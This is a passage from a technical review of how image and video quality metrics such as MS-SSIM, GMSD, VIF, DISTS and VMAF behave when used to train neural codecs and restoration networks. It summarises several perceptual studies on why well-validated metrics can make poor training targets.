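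Zhao, Gallo and colleagues (2015), in *Loss Functions for Image Restoration with Neural Networks*, saw the effect in networks that repair pictures. Those trained on MS-SSIM kept fine contrast well but shifted brightness and made colours duller, particularly in flat areas where at least one channel is strong, such as sky. One of their tasks was to clean up heavily compressed JPEG pictures:

| Training target | PSNR (dB) | MS-SSIM |
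|---|---|---|
| None (the JPEG picture itself) | 32.60 | 0.9672 |
| Squared error | 32.73 | 0.9692 |
| Absolute error | 32.96 | 0.9714 |
| MS-SSIM | 27.66 | 0.9674 |
| MS-SSIM plus absolute error | 33.25 | 0.9734 |

The network trained on MS-SSIM tripled the squared error of the pictures it was supposed to repair, while their MS-SSIM hardly changed. It scored below the other networks even on MS-SSIM. One possible reason is that the training used a simplified version of the metric, with every exponent set to 1 and windows of five widths instead of five picture sizes. The effect on error also varied a lot between tasks. Compared with training on squared error, training on MS-SSIM lowered PSNR by about half a decibel when enlarging pictures but did not lower it when removing noise.

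Optimising for a metric can still give good results even if the metric penalises some errors only lightly. In 2004, Wang and Bovik's group took a noisy picture with an MSE of 2,500, a typical error of 50 levels per pixel, and changed its pixels to raise SSIM while holding the MSE fixed. SSIM rose from 0.30 to 0.93, and the result preserved the local structures of the original very well.

The last row of the table is the remedy that Zhao and colleagues proposed, a mixture of MS-SSIM with a weight of 0.84 and absolute error with a weight of 0.16. The absolute error term counts a brightness shift in full wherever it occurs. This mixture scored best on every metric in all three tasks, but they did not have viewers rate the pictures. JPEG AI, an image compression standard built on neural networks, is trained with a similar mixture. According to *Artifact Filtering versus Artifact-Compensated Training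 in JPEG to JPEG AI Recompression* (Podtsepko, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the standard's training software uses squared error alone in the first of four stages and combines it with MS-SSIM in the other three.

### Training and ranking on the same metric

SSIM's designers left its use in optimising codecs as a question for later work. Neural networks made such optimisation much easier because they can be trained on any differentiable metric, and MS-SSIM was among the most popular metrics intended to reflect perception.

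In *Variational Image Compression with a Scale Hyperprior*, Ballé, Minnen and colleagues (2018) trained 32 models, half on squared error and half on MS-SSIM, at eight settings of λ. Half of the models had a "hyperprior", a small extra stream of data that describes how the spread of the coded values varies across the image, so that the values take fewer bits to store. The ranking of codecs depended heavily on the metric. By PSNR, the best learned codec came close to BPG, a hand-built format that applies the HEVC video standard to still pictures, and the models trained on MS-SSIM did poorly. By MS-SSIM, the models trained on it beat every other codec tested, and BPG and JPEG fell towards the bottom.

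Ballé's group did not find this surprising, because engineers had tuned the conventional codecs for squared error. But a table of MS-SSIM scores therefore compared codecs trained on the metric with codecs that had never used it. Papers still report two separately trained versions of a codec. *ShiftLIC* (2025) does so and treats MS-SSIM as a measure of perceived quality.

Ballé and colleagues looked at the pictures and found that the models trained on MS-SSIM and on squared error preserved a similar amount of detail, but in different places. In a photograph of an aeroplane on grass, the MS-SSIM model preserved more detail in the grass and less in the lettering on the aeroplane. Its version, at 0.19 bpp, scored 0.980 on MS-SSIM and 28.0 dB on PSNR. The squared-error version was nearly the same size and scored 0.971 and 32.3 dB. They thought the squared-error version looked better because the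 lettering matters to people.

The combined contrast and structure term explains the choice. Take grass with a standard deviation of 10 and lettering with one of 60, and suppose the decoder roughly preserves both contrasts. The denominators in this term are then about 259 and 7,259, so the same squared error lowers the term 28 times as much in the grass. Training therefore favours removing a small error from the grass even if that adds a large one to the lettering. *Efficient Learned Image Compression Through Knowledge Distillation* (2025) likewise reports good results on textures and unsatisfactory ones on text. Contrast masking does make errors harder to see, but blurred letters may be a serious loss even when the error is small relative to the contrast.

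Ballé's group concluded that neither metric captures the meaning of a picture, and recommended comparing codecs on more than one metric until someone ran proper tests with viewers.

### The codec with the best score loses

In *Human Perceptual Evaluations for Image Compression*, Patel, Appalaraju and Manmatha (2019) compared two hand-built codecs, BPG and JPEG 2000, with two learned ones trained on MS-SSIM. One was a 2018 codec by Mentzer and colleagues. The other was the codec from *End-to-end Optimized Image Compression*, which Patel and colleagues retrained on MS-SSIM instead of its original squared error.

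The test covered 143 pictures from four standard sets, each compressed by four codecs at 0.23, 0.37, 0.67 and 1.0 bits per pixel. Comparing the codecs two at a time gave six pairings and 3,432 pairs of compressed pictures. Five crowd workers judged each pair, for 17,160 judgements. They saw the original between the two compressed versions, with a magnifying glass that moved over all three at once, and had to choose the version more similar to the original, with no time limit. For each picture and file size, the codec with the most votes won.

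On the Kodak photographs, a standard test set, Mentzer's codec had the highest MS-SSIM at every file size, but BPG won clearly more pictures when people judged them. The retrained codec scored higher on MS-SSIM than both hand-built codecs, BPG and JPEG 2000, from about 0.3 bpp upwards, but it won none of the Kodak pictures. In one picture with lettering in the foreground, the text is legible in the BPG and JPEG 2000 versions but hard to read in both learned codecs' versions.

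MS-SSIM penalises moderate errors in high-contrast areas only lightly, which explains the illegible text better than the suggestion by Patel's group that the metric cannot distinguish a locally blurred patch from a sharp one. That suggestion isn't quite right, since blur lowers both the contrast and the structure terms.

The result is strong evidence that MS-SSIM ranked these codecs wrongly. It is weaker evidence about MS-SSIM as a training target, because neither learned codec was compared with the same network trained on a different loss. The learned codecs' networks may simply have been weaker than BPG. Ballé's 2018 models without a hyperprior, which resemble the older of the two learned codecs, also fell short of BPG on PSNR when trained on squared error. The test also cannot show that MS-SSIM is a better loss than squared error for learned codecs, because no codec in it was trained on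 squared error. Patel and colleagues infer that it is better because, with BPG left out, Mentzer's codec beat JPEG 2000 at the smaller file sizes despite a lower PSNR, but JPEG 2000 is not a learned codec.

Their companion paper, *Deep Perceptual Compression* (Patel, Appalaraju and Manmatha, 2019), comes closer to isolating the effect of the training target. They took Mentzer's design, changed the decoder slightly to avoid checkerboard patterns, and trained it on an equal mixture of MS-SSIM and LPIPS, a metric that compares neural-network features and was fitted to human judgements. The test grew to five codecs, 5,720 pairs and 28,600 judgements. On the Kodak pictures, the new codec beat JPEG 2000 and both other learned codecs at every file size, and did about as well as BPG. Mentzer's codec again had the highest MS-SSIM but came fourth. Most of the improvement over Mentzer's codec probably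 comes from the new target, since the two designs differ little otherwise. MS-SSIM was still half of the mixture, and the paper reports that LPIPS needed it as a stabiliser.

A test without human judges gave a similar result. A standard object detector reached an average precision of 40.1 per cent on uncompressed pictures. It lost the least accuracy on the new codec's output, with BPG close behind at 1.0 bpp.

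The companion paper also gives a general reason for the wrong rankings. PSNR and MS-SSIM may be reasonable for comparing hand-built codecs, which cannot optimise them directly, but a network can train on the score itself. This is an example of the extremal Goodhart effect described in section 1, because MS-SSIM was validated against ratings of JPEG and JPEG 2000 pictures, and the learned codecs produced a different kind of picture.

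### Evidence in favour of MS-SSIM

In *Perceptual Quality Study on Deep Learning Based Image Compression*, Cheng, Akyazi and colleagues (2019) trained the same network once on squared error and once on MS-SSIM, and compared both versions with HEVC, JPEG 2000 and JPEG XT, an extension of JPEG. In a laboratory with a calibrated monitor, 16 people rated compressed versions of seven high-resolution pictures, one at a time, on a scale from bad to excellent.

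The MS-SSIM codec came second overall. HEVC beat it at most settings, but at the second-lowest of four file sizes the two were statistically comparable, and on a portrait of a woman the MS-SSIM codec won. At that size it also beat its twin on three of the seven pictures and never lost to it. The advantage shrank to two pictures and then one as files grew, and at the largest size the twin won one as well. (The statistical comparison left out the lowest file size, which some codecs could not reach.)

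Training on MS-SSIM helped, mostly in small files. But viewers preferred HEVC to the MS-SSIM codec, even though HEVC had a much lower MS-SSIM. Cheng and colleagues found that both MS-SSIM and PSNR correlated poorly with the viewers' ratings.

Mohammadi and Ascenso made the cleanest comparison of targets in *Perceptual impact of the loss function on deep-learning image coding performance* (2023). They trained the 2018 hyperprior codec on squared error, then fine-tuned it separately on nine metrics, including squared error. They kept file size in the loss throughout, and they criticise the earlier comparison by Ding and colleagues for not doing so. They adjusted λ until each version came within 10 per cent of 0.1, 0.4 or 0.7 bpp.

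Mohammadi and Ascenso divided 120 crowd workers among three sessions and tested six pictures. The workers saw two decoded versions of a picture side by side and said which was better, or that the two were similar, until they had ranked all nine versions. Mohammadi and Ascenso discarded the answers of 12 workers who contradicted themselves too often.

Codecs trained for MS-SSIM and DISTS did best overall. DISTS compares neural-network features and tolerates small changes in texture. At 0.4 bits per pixel (bpp), MS-SSIM was best on five of the six pictures. At 0.7 bpp, DISTS led, although MS-SSIM and squared error did better on a racing car and a domed church. At 0.1 bpp, MS-SSIM and DISTS did best, and on the church MS-SSIM gave a sharper picture while DISTS left ripples around edges. Squared error was often a close second, despite its blur.

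At 0.1 bpp, the codec trained on MS-SSIM failed to give the face in the portrait "Ponytail" a natural skin colour. Its version received 8 per cent of the votes, when an equal share among the nine versions would have been 11 per cent. The MS-SSIM formula gives reason to expect trouble with faces, because skin is smooth and often bright, and a uniform colour shift there barely lowers the score. Cheng and colleagues explain the result for their own portrait by saying that MS-SSIM suits faces because it preserves structure and people are sensitive to faces. The "Ponytail" result counts against this explanation, because a face can keep its structure and still lose its natural colour.

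### How the studies can disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing MS-SSIM training with different alternatives. BPG and HEVC use the same compression method, and it beat the codecs trained on MS-SSIM in Patel's tests and, with one exception, in Cheng's. MS-SSIM did well when compared with other training targets for the same network. A codec can therefore gain from training on MS-SSIM and still lose to a better codec with a lower MS-SSIM score. Mohammadi and Ascenso tested no hand-built codec, so their results cannot show whether the MS-SSIM version would have beaten BPG.

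The benefit of training for MS-SSIM also depends on file size. In Patel's first test, without BPG, Mentzer's codec beat JPEG 2000 in small files and lost to it in large ones, and Cheng's group found that the advantage of MS-SSIM over squared error shrank as files grew. This pattern is plausible because blur is worst at low bitrates and MS-SSIM heavily penalises the loss of faint texture. But Mohammadi and Ascenso found that squared error did relatively worse at 0.7 bpp than at smaller sizes, which doesn't fit the pattern, and the wrong skin colour appeared at the smallest size.

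When a test uses only six or seven pictures, one more photograph with lettering, or one more portrait with odd skin, could change how the training targets rank. Patel's 143 pictures are a more reliable sample, although 100 of them came from a single set of urban scenes, full of the sharp, high-contrast edges where MS-SSIM penalises error least.

Viewers also answered different questions. Patel's workers compared each version with the original and could magnify it, so a duller sky or a smudged letter counted against a codec. In the other two studies, people judged quality without the original beside the picture, so they may not have noticed if it was slightly darker or duller. Skin is an exception, because people know roughly what colour a face should be. Judging without the original probably favoured codecs trained for MS-SSIM, which penalises uniform shifts least, though nobody has repeated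 one of these tests with only the question changed.

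## Eleven metrics used to train the same networks

Most of the tests in section 3 compared MS-SSIM with only one or two other targets, and several compared codecs that also differed in other ways. Ding and colleagues trained copies of the same networks on eleven metrics and showed the results to viewers. How well a metric rated picture quality was a poor guide to how well it worked as a training target.

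### Recovering the original

Their first test optimises a picture directly, without a network. It starts with an original and a bad picture, which is either random noise or a heavily compressed JPEG of that original. A program changes the bad picture's pixels in small steps, each in the direction that improves the metric's score against the original, until the score stops improving. No limit on file size or other constraint prevents the program from producing an exact copy.

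Optimising squared error trivially recovers the original picture, so Ding's group tried 17 other metrics. Optimising MS-SSIM or DISTS also recovered it, as did optimising PAMSE, a variant of squared error, or NLPD, which passes both pictures through a model of early vision before comparing them. Optimising many of the others did not. Every run greatly improved the score, but many made the picture worse. For example, optimising DeepIQA or PieAPP, two neural-network metrics trained on human ratings, made a blocky JPEG look worse.

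The explanation is that some metrics discard information when they convert a picture into their internal representation. Many pictures then share the original's representation, and all of them get the perfect score. With an injective metric, as section 1 noted, only the original does. For example, a metric that uses only the differences between neighbouring pixels converts the rows 10, 20, 40 and 110, 120, 140 both to 10, 20, so a program optimising for that metric cannot determine which row was the original.

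Ding's group calls such a conversion surjective. In mathematics, the word means only that a function reaches every possible output, and such a function need not lose any information. In this literature, it means many-to-one.

The same four researchers had run a smaller version of the test in *Image Quality Assessment: Unifying Structure and Texture Similarity* (2020), the paper that introduced DISTS. When the optimisation started from noise, GMSD and GTI-CNN failed badly. GMSD compares gradients, or how steeply brightness changes from pixel to pixel. GTI-CNN is a network designed to ignore small shifts and distortions of shape, but it also discards much other information. LPIPS recovered most of the picture but left visible artefacts. DISTS recovered all of it because its representation includes the picture's own pixels. *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality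 Assessment* (2021), which proposes a successor to DISTS, describes both LPIPS and DISTS as "(nearly) injective".

A failure in this test can also occur because the program follows the gradient and gets stuck at a local optimum, a picture that no small change improves, even though the original would score better. Ding's group acknowledges both causes, and the test doesn't separate them. Surjective metrics generally did better when the program started from the JPEG than from noise, since the JPEG already had roughly the right brightness everywhere.

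Passing is also only limited evidence that a metric is a good training target, because a lossy codec, unlike this program, can't reach the original. Squared error, for example, passes perfectly but still produces blur.

### A perfect score for a uniformly bad picture

GMSD shows how a metric can be good at ranking test pictures and have enormous blind spots. Xue, Mou and colleagues (2013) proposed it in *Gradient Magnitude Similarity Deviation*. At each pixel it computes the gradient magnitude, which is the steepness of the brightness change regardless of direction, in the original (m_r) and in the distorted picture (m_d). It then compares the two:

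GMS = (2·m_r·m_d + c) / (m_r² + m_d² + c), with c = 0.0026.

Pixel values run from 0 to 1 here, and GMS is 1 where the magnitudes agree. GMSD is the standard deviation of the local values over the picture, whereas most metrics would average them. The best score is therefore 0.

Xue and colleagues compared a noisy photograph with a blurred one that viewers rated much worse. The average similarity was nearly the same for both, at 0.885 and 0.875, but the standard deviations, 0.142 and 0.195, matched the viewers' ranking. Damage in real photographs tends to be uneven, and on their test pictures the standard deviation predicted viewers' ratings better than the average did.

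Suppose the gradient magnitude is 0.2 at every pixel of an original, and a codec halves the contrast in the left half of the picture. In that half, m_d is 0.1 and the similarity is 0.0426/0.0526, or 0.81. In the untouched half the similarity is 1, so the standard deviation over the whole picture is 0.095. If the codec then halves the contrast in the right half too, the similarity is 0.81 everywhere, the standard deviation is 0, and the picture gets a perfect score. Flat grey would also get a perfect score, because the similarity would be 0.061 everywhere.

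| What the codec does | Similarity, left half | Similarity, right half | GMSD (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Halves the contrast on the left | 0.81 | 1 | 0.095 |
| Halves the contrast everywhere | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Turns everything flat grey | 0.061 | 0.061 | 0 |

Real photographs have gradients of many sizes, so a codec can't easily reach exactly zero this way. But reducing the standard deviation still means moving every similarity value towards the average, raising the low ones and lowering the high ones. Unless the decoded picture is already exact, GMSD's gradient therefore favours damaging its better parts.

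Using gradient magnitudes also gives some altered pictures a perfect score. Adding 0.1 to every pixel leaves the magnitudes unchanged, so the brighter picture scores a perfect 0 despite a PSNR of 20 dB. A photographic negative also scores 0, because gradient magnitudes don't show whether brightness is rising or falling.

GMSD still did well in validation. On TID2008, the predecessor of TID2013, its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.891, the highest of 13 metrics. The weakness appears in the breakdown by type of distortion, where the correlation was 0.649 for shifts in average brightness and only 0.466 for changes in contrast. These were two of 17 types, so they had little effect on the overall correlation. Xue and colleagues thought that its simple formula made GMSD a better candidate than SSIM for designing compression algorithms.

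### Forty-four networks

After the recovery test, Ding's group dropped the metrics that had done worst and some that closely resembled others, then added mean absolute error (MAE), leaving eleven. Fortunately, the screening was loose enough that GMSD stayed in, so the group also trained networks on metrics with known blind spots.

They used four tasks: removing noise, removing motion blur, enlarging a picture fourfold (super-resolution), and compression. They trained one network for each combination of metric and task, 44 in all. In the compression task, the encoder produces 64 two-valued numbers for every block of 16 × 16 pixels, so each block takes at most 64 bits, or 0.25 bits per pixel. The loss contained no term for file size. The metrics' scores run on very different scales, so adding one would have meant finding a suitable λ for every metric, which the group judged too slow.

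All 44 networks first trained on MAE and then on their assigned metric. Several metrics needed this head start, since they gave unreasonable results from a poor starting point. FSIM and VSI needed extra help on top of it, with smaller training steps and a cap on the size of the gradient. (VSI compares gradients, colour and saliency, an estimate of which parts of a picture attract attention.)

A bad picture could mean that training had failed. Ding's group checked for this by scoring every network's results with every metric. If training had worked, a network trained on VSI should get a better VSI score than the ten networks trained on other metrics, and likewise for each metric. This held for 43 of the 44 networks. The exception was the deblurring network trained on MAE, which came second on MAE, just behind the one trained on NLPD. Since training almost always worked, most of what viewers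 disliked must have come from the metrics themselves.

*HoOPOE* (2026) reaches a similar diagnosis for holographic displays. Optimising CVVDP, a metric based on the eye's sensitivity to contrast, produced pictures that were visibly degraded despite their high predicted quality. *HoOPOE* considers poor convergence as an explanation but attributes the problem to pictures that the metric systematically misjudges.

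### What the viewers preferred

The test pictures were 20 photographs not used in training. The eleven results for each photograph and task formed 55 pairs, for a total of 4,400. Twenty-five people aged 18 to 22 compared the results on a calibrated screen, and at least five of them judged each pair. They saw the original between the two results and had to choose the better result. They could zoom in and had no time limit.

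A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns such choices into one score μ per metric. The probability that result i beats result j is

e^μᵢ / (e^μᵢ + e^μⱼ),

so a lead of 1 means winning about 73 per cent of the time. The table gives these scores for compression, together with two correlations that the next part discusses. The TID2013 figures are for colour pictures.

| Metric | What it compares | Viewers' score as a target | Correlation on TID2013 | Correlation on the compression results |
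|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISTS | Network features, with tolerance for texture | 2.61 | 0.830 | 0.855 |
| LPIPS | Network features | 2.35 | 0.670 | 0.782 |
| MS-SSIM | Brightness, contrast, structure | 1.58 | 0.816 | 0.346 |
| MAE | Pixel values | 1.53 | – | 0.455 |
| MAD | Visible errors and filter statistics | 0.68 | 0.740 | 0.382 |
| NLPD | Output of an early-vision model | 0.29 | 0.808 | 0.309 |
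| FSIM | Edges and gradients | −0.37 | 0.851 | 0.127 |
| VIF | Information that survives | −1.64 | 0.654 | 0.018 |
| VSI | Gradients, colour, saliency | −2.00 | 0.889 | 0.091 |
| GMSD | Spread of gradient errors | −2.06 | 0.823 | 0.127 |
| CW-SSIM | Structure, with tolerance for small shifts | −4.26 | 0.725 | 0.018 |

Seven of the ten perceptual metrics produced codecs that viewers ranked below the one trained on mean absolute error (MAE). Based on the ranking scores, viewers would choose the MAE version over the VSI version about 97 times in 100. All the codecs started from MAE training, so for the metrics near the bottom of the table, further training very probably made the pictures worse while the metric's score improved.

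MS-SSIM did not differ significantly from MAE on any of the four tasks. On compression, the gap of 0.05 corresponds to winning 51 per cent of the time. The result is surprising because MS-SSIM predicts human ratings far better than MAE does. MS-SSIM looked better in the section 3 experiments, where it usually beat squared error, but squared error is often a worse loss than MAE for restoring pictures. A test with 20 photographs could also miss a small gain.

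DISTS and LPIPS came first and second in deblurring, super-resolution and compression, and the difference between them was significant only in super-resolution. In denoising, MS-SSIM and MAE led, while LPIPS and DISTS came fourth and fifth, but the top seven metrics were so close that the first would beat the seventh only 58 per cent of the time. Ding's group suggests that the results differ because the first three tasks involve restoring lost detail, which suits metrics that represent fine texture, while denoising involves telling noise from detail. LPIPS and DISTS sometimes scored leftover noise in smooth areas as plausible texture. MS-SSIM and MAE favour smooth results, which helps in denoising but is a fault in compression.

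### Good judges and good targets

VSI had the highest correlation on TID2013 of any metric in the table but came ninth as a target for compression. LPIPS came second, despite having nearly the lowest TID2013 correlation. Across the ten metrics with a TID2013 figure, the rank correlation between that figure and the viewers' score is −0.03, though ten metrics are too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction.

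The last column of the table measures how closely each metric's ranking of the eleven compression networks matches the viewers' ranking. VSI fell from 0.889 on TID2013 to 0.091, while LPIPS rose from 0.670 to 0.782. The two columns are probably on slightly different scales. The paper labels both as Spearman's coefficient, but all 44 values it reports for the four tasks are odd multiples of 1/55. That pattern fits Kendall's coefficient, which is based on how many of the 55 pairs of networks a metric puts in the right order and is usually lower than Spearman's. If these are Kendall values, VSI ordered 30 pairs as the viewers did and 25 the other way round, which is little better than chance, while LPIPS ordered 49 pairs as the viewers did and 6 the other way round.

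Part of VSI's poor result follows from the set-up, because VSI had to rank its own network first and viewers ranked that network ninth. On the same reading, this accounts for 8 of VSI's 25 mistakes. VSI also misjudged pictures from networks trained on other metrics, getting only 28 of the 45 pairs without its own network right.

Metrics can also lose accuracy on new kinds of distortion when nobody has optimised them. Ding's group also ran the metrics on older sets of rated pictures produced by restoration algorithms. On two sets of enlarged pictures, VSI reached 0.710 and 0.584, well below its TID2013 figure. On the new study's super-resolution results, which included networks trained to optimise VSI and similar metrics, it reached 0.018. The drops aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that unfamiliar pictures reduced VSI's accuracy and that optimisation removed most of what remained.

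PieAPP is the clearest example of a metric that measures quality well but would make a bad training target. It had failed the recovery test, so nobody trained a network on it. But its scores for the compressed pictures agreed with 82 per cent of the viewers' votes, close to the 83 per cent for LPIPS and DISTS and far above the 58 per cent for VSI. The information PieAPP discards does no harm as long as the pictures come from a process that never learned to exploit that omission. Ding's group therefore thinks that surjective metrics can still monitor quality, or choose the settings of an image-processing program, if the range of choices is limited and well controlled.

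A metric can also be useful for training even if it predicts human ratings poorly. A discriminator helps many systems produce realistic pictures, but when the group used one to rate the pictures in LIVE, its correlation with the human ratings was only 0.366.

### Artefacts and their causes

The networks made many of their mistakes consistently enough to trace them back to the metrics.

Networks trained with MAE, MS-SSIM and NLPD produced blurry images. The blur comes from the averaging described in section 2. All three metrics are injective, so a blind spot can't be the cause.

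Networks trained on FSIM, VSI and GMSD produced ringing, a set of ripples alongside edges. These three metrics depend heavily on gradient magnitude and give little or no weight to brightness. Gradient magnitude is the same whether brightness rises or falls, so a network that has lost the real texture can take what Ding's group calls a shortcut and fill the gap with ripples of about the right steepness, which still earn much of the score.

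Training with MAD, the "most apparent distortion" metric, produced white dots. Where a picture is badly distorted, MAD compares summary statistics from a bank of filters. These statistics don't capture all the structure in natural pictures, so MAD can't distinguish the correct pattern from a spotted one with the same statistics.

Training on VIF produced far too much contrast. VIF estimates how much information about the original reaches the viewer, assuming that the eye adds a fixed amount of noise. If the signal is 15 times as strong as that noise, the original delivers ½·log₂(1 + 15), or 2 bits per value. Increasing the contrast by half makes the signal 2.25 times as strong, so the copy delivers ½·log₂(1 + 33.75), or 2.56 bits. VIF divides the second number by the first, giving the copy a score of 1.28, compared with 1 for the original. The designers were right that a mild contrast boost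 can make a picture look better than the original, but the formula sets no limit on the boost it rewards. On one test photograph, the codec trained on VIF had a PSNR of 14.75 dB, which corresponds to a typical error of 47 levels out of 255, compared with 11 levels for the codec trained on MAE. Ding's group blames the way VIF scales its estimate using only the variance of the original, and expects that including the variance of the processed picture would reduce the problem.

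Shifts in brightness and colour had two likely causes. GMSD ignores brightness, and the network trained on it produced dark pictures when denoising. MS-SSIM, NLPD and several others were designed for grey pictures, and scoring red, green and blue separately takes no account of hue or saturation. The codec trained on NLPD turned a photograph of an aeroplane reddish. The codec trained on CW-SSIM, which was designed to tolerate small shifts in position, covered the same photograph with a regular pattern, which fits the metric's last place in the table.

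Ding's group compares these pictures to adversarial examples for image classifiers, in which a change too small for people to see makes the classifier give the wrong answer. Here, a large and ugly change barely affects the metric's score.

### Pictures made to separate two metrics

The idea of optimising a metric to find its faults predates neural codecs. Wang and Simoncelli (2008) turned it into a systematic method in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, which is unrelated to the MAD metric. They argued that no collection of rated pictures can cover the space of possible ones. Even if each of N pixels could only be "high" or "low", covering every combination would take 2^N pictures. They therefore proposed that a computer search for the few pictures most likely to prove a metric wrong.

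The method takes two metrics and a starting picture. It holds the score on the first metric fixed and searches for the pictures that score best and worst on the second. If viewers comparing these two pictures easily see a difference in quality, the first metric is wrong, because it gives both the same score. Then the two metrics swap roles.

Wang and Simoncelli explain this with a bright square on a darker background. One model defines perceived contrast as the difference in brightness between the two, and a rival divides that difference by the background's brightness. In an example where brightness can range from 10 to 100, a square of 40 on a background of 20 has a contrast of 20 under the first model and 1 under the second.

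| Held fixed | Background and square | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 10 and 30 | 20 | 2 |
| Difference | 80 and 100 | 20 | 0.25 |
| Ratio | 10 and 20 | 10 | 1 |
| Ratio | 50 and 100 | 50 | 1 |

If viewers see much more contrast in the first row than in the second, the difference model is wrong. If they see equal contrast in the last two rows, the ratio model is not ruled out. These two comparisons may be enough to decide between the models without a large survey of squares and backgrounds.

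For photographs, the search uses gradients. At each step, the program finds the direction in which the second metric changes fastest and removes the part that would change the first metric. It moves the picture slightly in the remaining direction, then corrects any drift in the first metric's score. Wang's group had already done half of this in 2004, when they raised the SSIM of a noisy picture while holding its squared error fixed.

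Wang and Simoncelli compared squared error with SSIM, using ten originals with ten levels of added noise. Five people, one of them an author, each judged the resulting 200 pairs twice. At the lowest noise levels, nobody could tell the two pictures in a pair apart. At medium and high levels, pairs with equal squared error were much easier to tell apart than pairs with equal SSIM, so SSIM did better. But SSIM also had faults. In one pair with equal SSIM, a picture with extreme damage in a few places looked worse than one with damage all over. At high noise levels, the viewers also disagreed about which picture was better in pairs with equal SSIM.

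The 2008 method can refute a metric but can't prove one right. The search may stop at a local optimum, so a pair that looks the same to viewers is only weak evidence for the metric. The pictures can also be very unnatural, and an engineer may reasonably not care how a metric treats pictures that no codec would produce. Ding's group sees its own study as a way to avoid this second problem. Its pictures are also generated automatically, but by networks trained for a real task, so a picture that reveals a flaw in VSI could have come from an actual codec.

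Other researchers have since varied the idea. *From Global to Granular* (2026) starts from a slightly degraded picture and improves its score on one metric while preventing its score on a rival metric from improving. When DISTS was among the rivals, raising the MS-SSIM score still made the pictures look better. This is useful evidence for MS-SSIM on high-quality pictures, where the differences are small. *When No-Reference Image Quality Models Meet MAP Estimation in Diffusion Latents* (2024) applies the idea to metrics that need no original. It reports that current ones can guide optimisation in a set-up that balances the metric's score against a separate term for how plausible the picture is.

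### What a target needs, and how far the results carry

Ding's group wants future metrics to have four properties. Distances in the internal representation should match how different two pictures look to people. Only one picture should get the best score, which requires an injective representation. The score should be differentiable, with gradients that behave well in a network with millions of parameters, and it should be quick to compute. The group knew of no metric with all four properties. LPIPS and DISTS did best in the viewers' judgement, but they are slow and hard to interpret.

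The compression results support the requirement that a metric have a unique best picture fairly well. MAE, MS-SSIM, NLPD and DISTS have one, LPIPS nearly does, and the codecs trained on these five all scored above zero with viewers. Of the codecs trained on the other six, only MAD's did. Injectivity did not guarantee success, since NLPD came eighth in deblurring, and it can't explain why DISTS did so much better than MAE. That difference must come from the weights. Designers can also make any metric injective by adding the raw pixels to its representation, as DISTS does, but if the pixels count for very little, a serious error may still barely change the score.

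Mohammadi and Ascenso's objection (section 3) that the compression loss left out file size is fair in so far as practical codecs train differently. But a fixed ceiling on file size also forces an encoder to choose what to keep, as in the two-bit codec of section 1, and all the codecs here produced files of nearly the same size. The main failures also recurred when Mohammadi and Ascenso used the more realistic loss. They dropped VIF and CW-SSIM after early trials because of poor results or unstable training, and they found colour shifts and low contrast with GMSD and NLPD.

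Ding's group points out that which artefacts appear depends on the network's design, its starting point and the optimisation method. This seems right, and it limits what one can conclude about a metric from a single network. MAD may have failures other than white dots, and the dots may not appear with every network. Starting from MAE probably also made some metrics look safer than they are, because the networks were already producing nearly good pictures before they were trained on the metric. The recovery test from pure noise gives an idea of what happens without that starting point.

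The handling of colour may have put some metrics at a disadvantage. Six of the eleven didn't support colour, so the researchers extended them. This barely changed the six metrics' correlations on TID2013, but that is weak reassurance, because those correlations revealed little about how well a metric worked for training. The four researchers had also designed the winning metric, DISTS. But the viewers didn't know the purpose of the study, and Mohammadi and Ascenso, who had no part in DISTS, also found it to be one of the two best targets.

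Each of the 44 networks was trained on a single metric, whereas many current systems combine a metric with a discriminator. Ding's group briefly tried this combination by replacing most of an existing deblurring network's loss with DISTS while keeping the discriminator. Two example pictures came out sharper, though no viewers rated them. *The Unanticipated Asymmetry Between Perceptual Optimization and Assessment* (2025) studied such combinations in super-resolution and again found that metrics that excel at assessment aren't necessarily effective training targets. Once the metric was reasonably accurate, the discriminator tended to dominate the result, and the paper raises the question of whether better metrics would still make much difference to such systems.

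## VMAF and encoders that sharpen the picture before compressing it

The codec trained on VIF in section 4 produced far too much contrast, because VIF gives a copy with boosted contrast a better score than the original. VIF is also a component of VMAF (Video Multimethod Assessment Fusion), a metric that Netflix released in 2016 and that much of the video industry now uses to compare and tune encoders. According to the project page, Netflix's *VMAF*, the Alliance for Open Media, the group behind the AV1 video format, specifies Netflix's software as the standard measuring tool for its codec tests. An ordinary sharpening filter applied before compression can raise the VMAF score, without training a network.

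### Six numbers per frame

For every frame, VMAF computes six numbers from the original and the processed video. Four are VIF scores, each for detail of a different size. The fifth is the detail loss metric (DLM), which estimates how much of the original's detail survives. The sixth is motion, the average change in brightness from one frame to the next, included because viewers notice less damage when a scene moves quickly. A support vector regression, a standard machine-learning method for fitting a smooth function to examples, then combines the six numbers into one score.

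Netflix fitted the regression to human ratings. According to a guide to VMAF by Fora Soft, a video software company, viewers watched ten-second clips from Netflix's catalogue, encoded at many resolutions and quality levels, and rated each one from bad to excellent. "Bad" corresponds to a VMAF score of about 20 and "excellent" to 100. The guide also gives Netflix's rule of thumb that most viewers notice a difference of about 6 points, while differences below 2 points are not meaningful.

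Bampis, Li and Bovik (2018), in *SpatioTemporal Feature Integration and Model Fusion for Full Reference Video Quality Assessment*, explain that metrics which analyse movement in detail perform well but are slow, and that Netflix wanted good accuracy with a reasonable amount of computation. VMAF therefore analyses frames mostly one at a time, and motion is the only one of its six numbers that depends on more than one frame.

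VMAF also has two blind spots of the kind described in section 1. It misses colour errors completely because it uses only the brightness channel, as *Perceptual Video Quality Prediction Emphasizing Chroma Distortions* (Chen, Bampis and colleagues, 2020) points out. It should also miss a uniform change in brightness. VIF and DLM measure local variation, and the motion feature measures differences between frames, so adding 10 to every pixel leaves all six numbers unchanged unless some pixels hit the upper limit of 255.

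### Why added contrast raises the score

Zhi Li, one of VMAF's developers at Netflix, traced the effect of sharpening to two of the components. In a memo, Li (2020), in *On VMAF's property in the presence of image enhancement operations*, starts with VIF, which treats each small area of the processed picture as the original multiplied by a gain g, plus some noise. Its formula is

VIF = Σ log₂(1 + g²S / (σ_V² + σ_N²)) / Σ log₂(1 + S / σ_N²).

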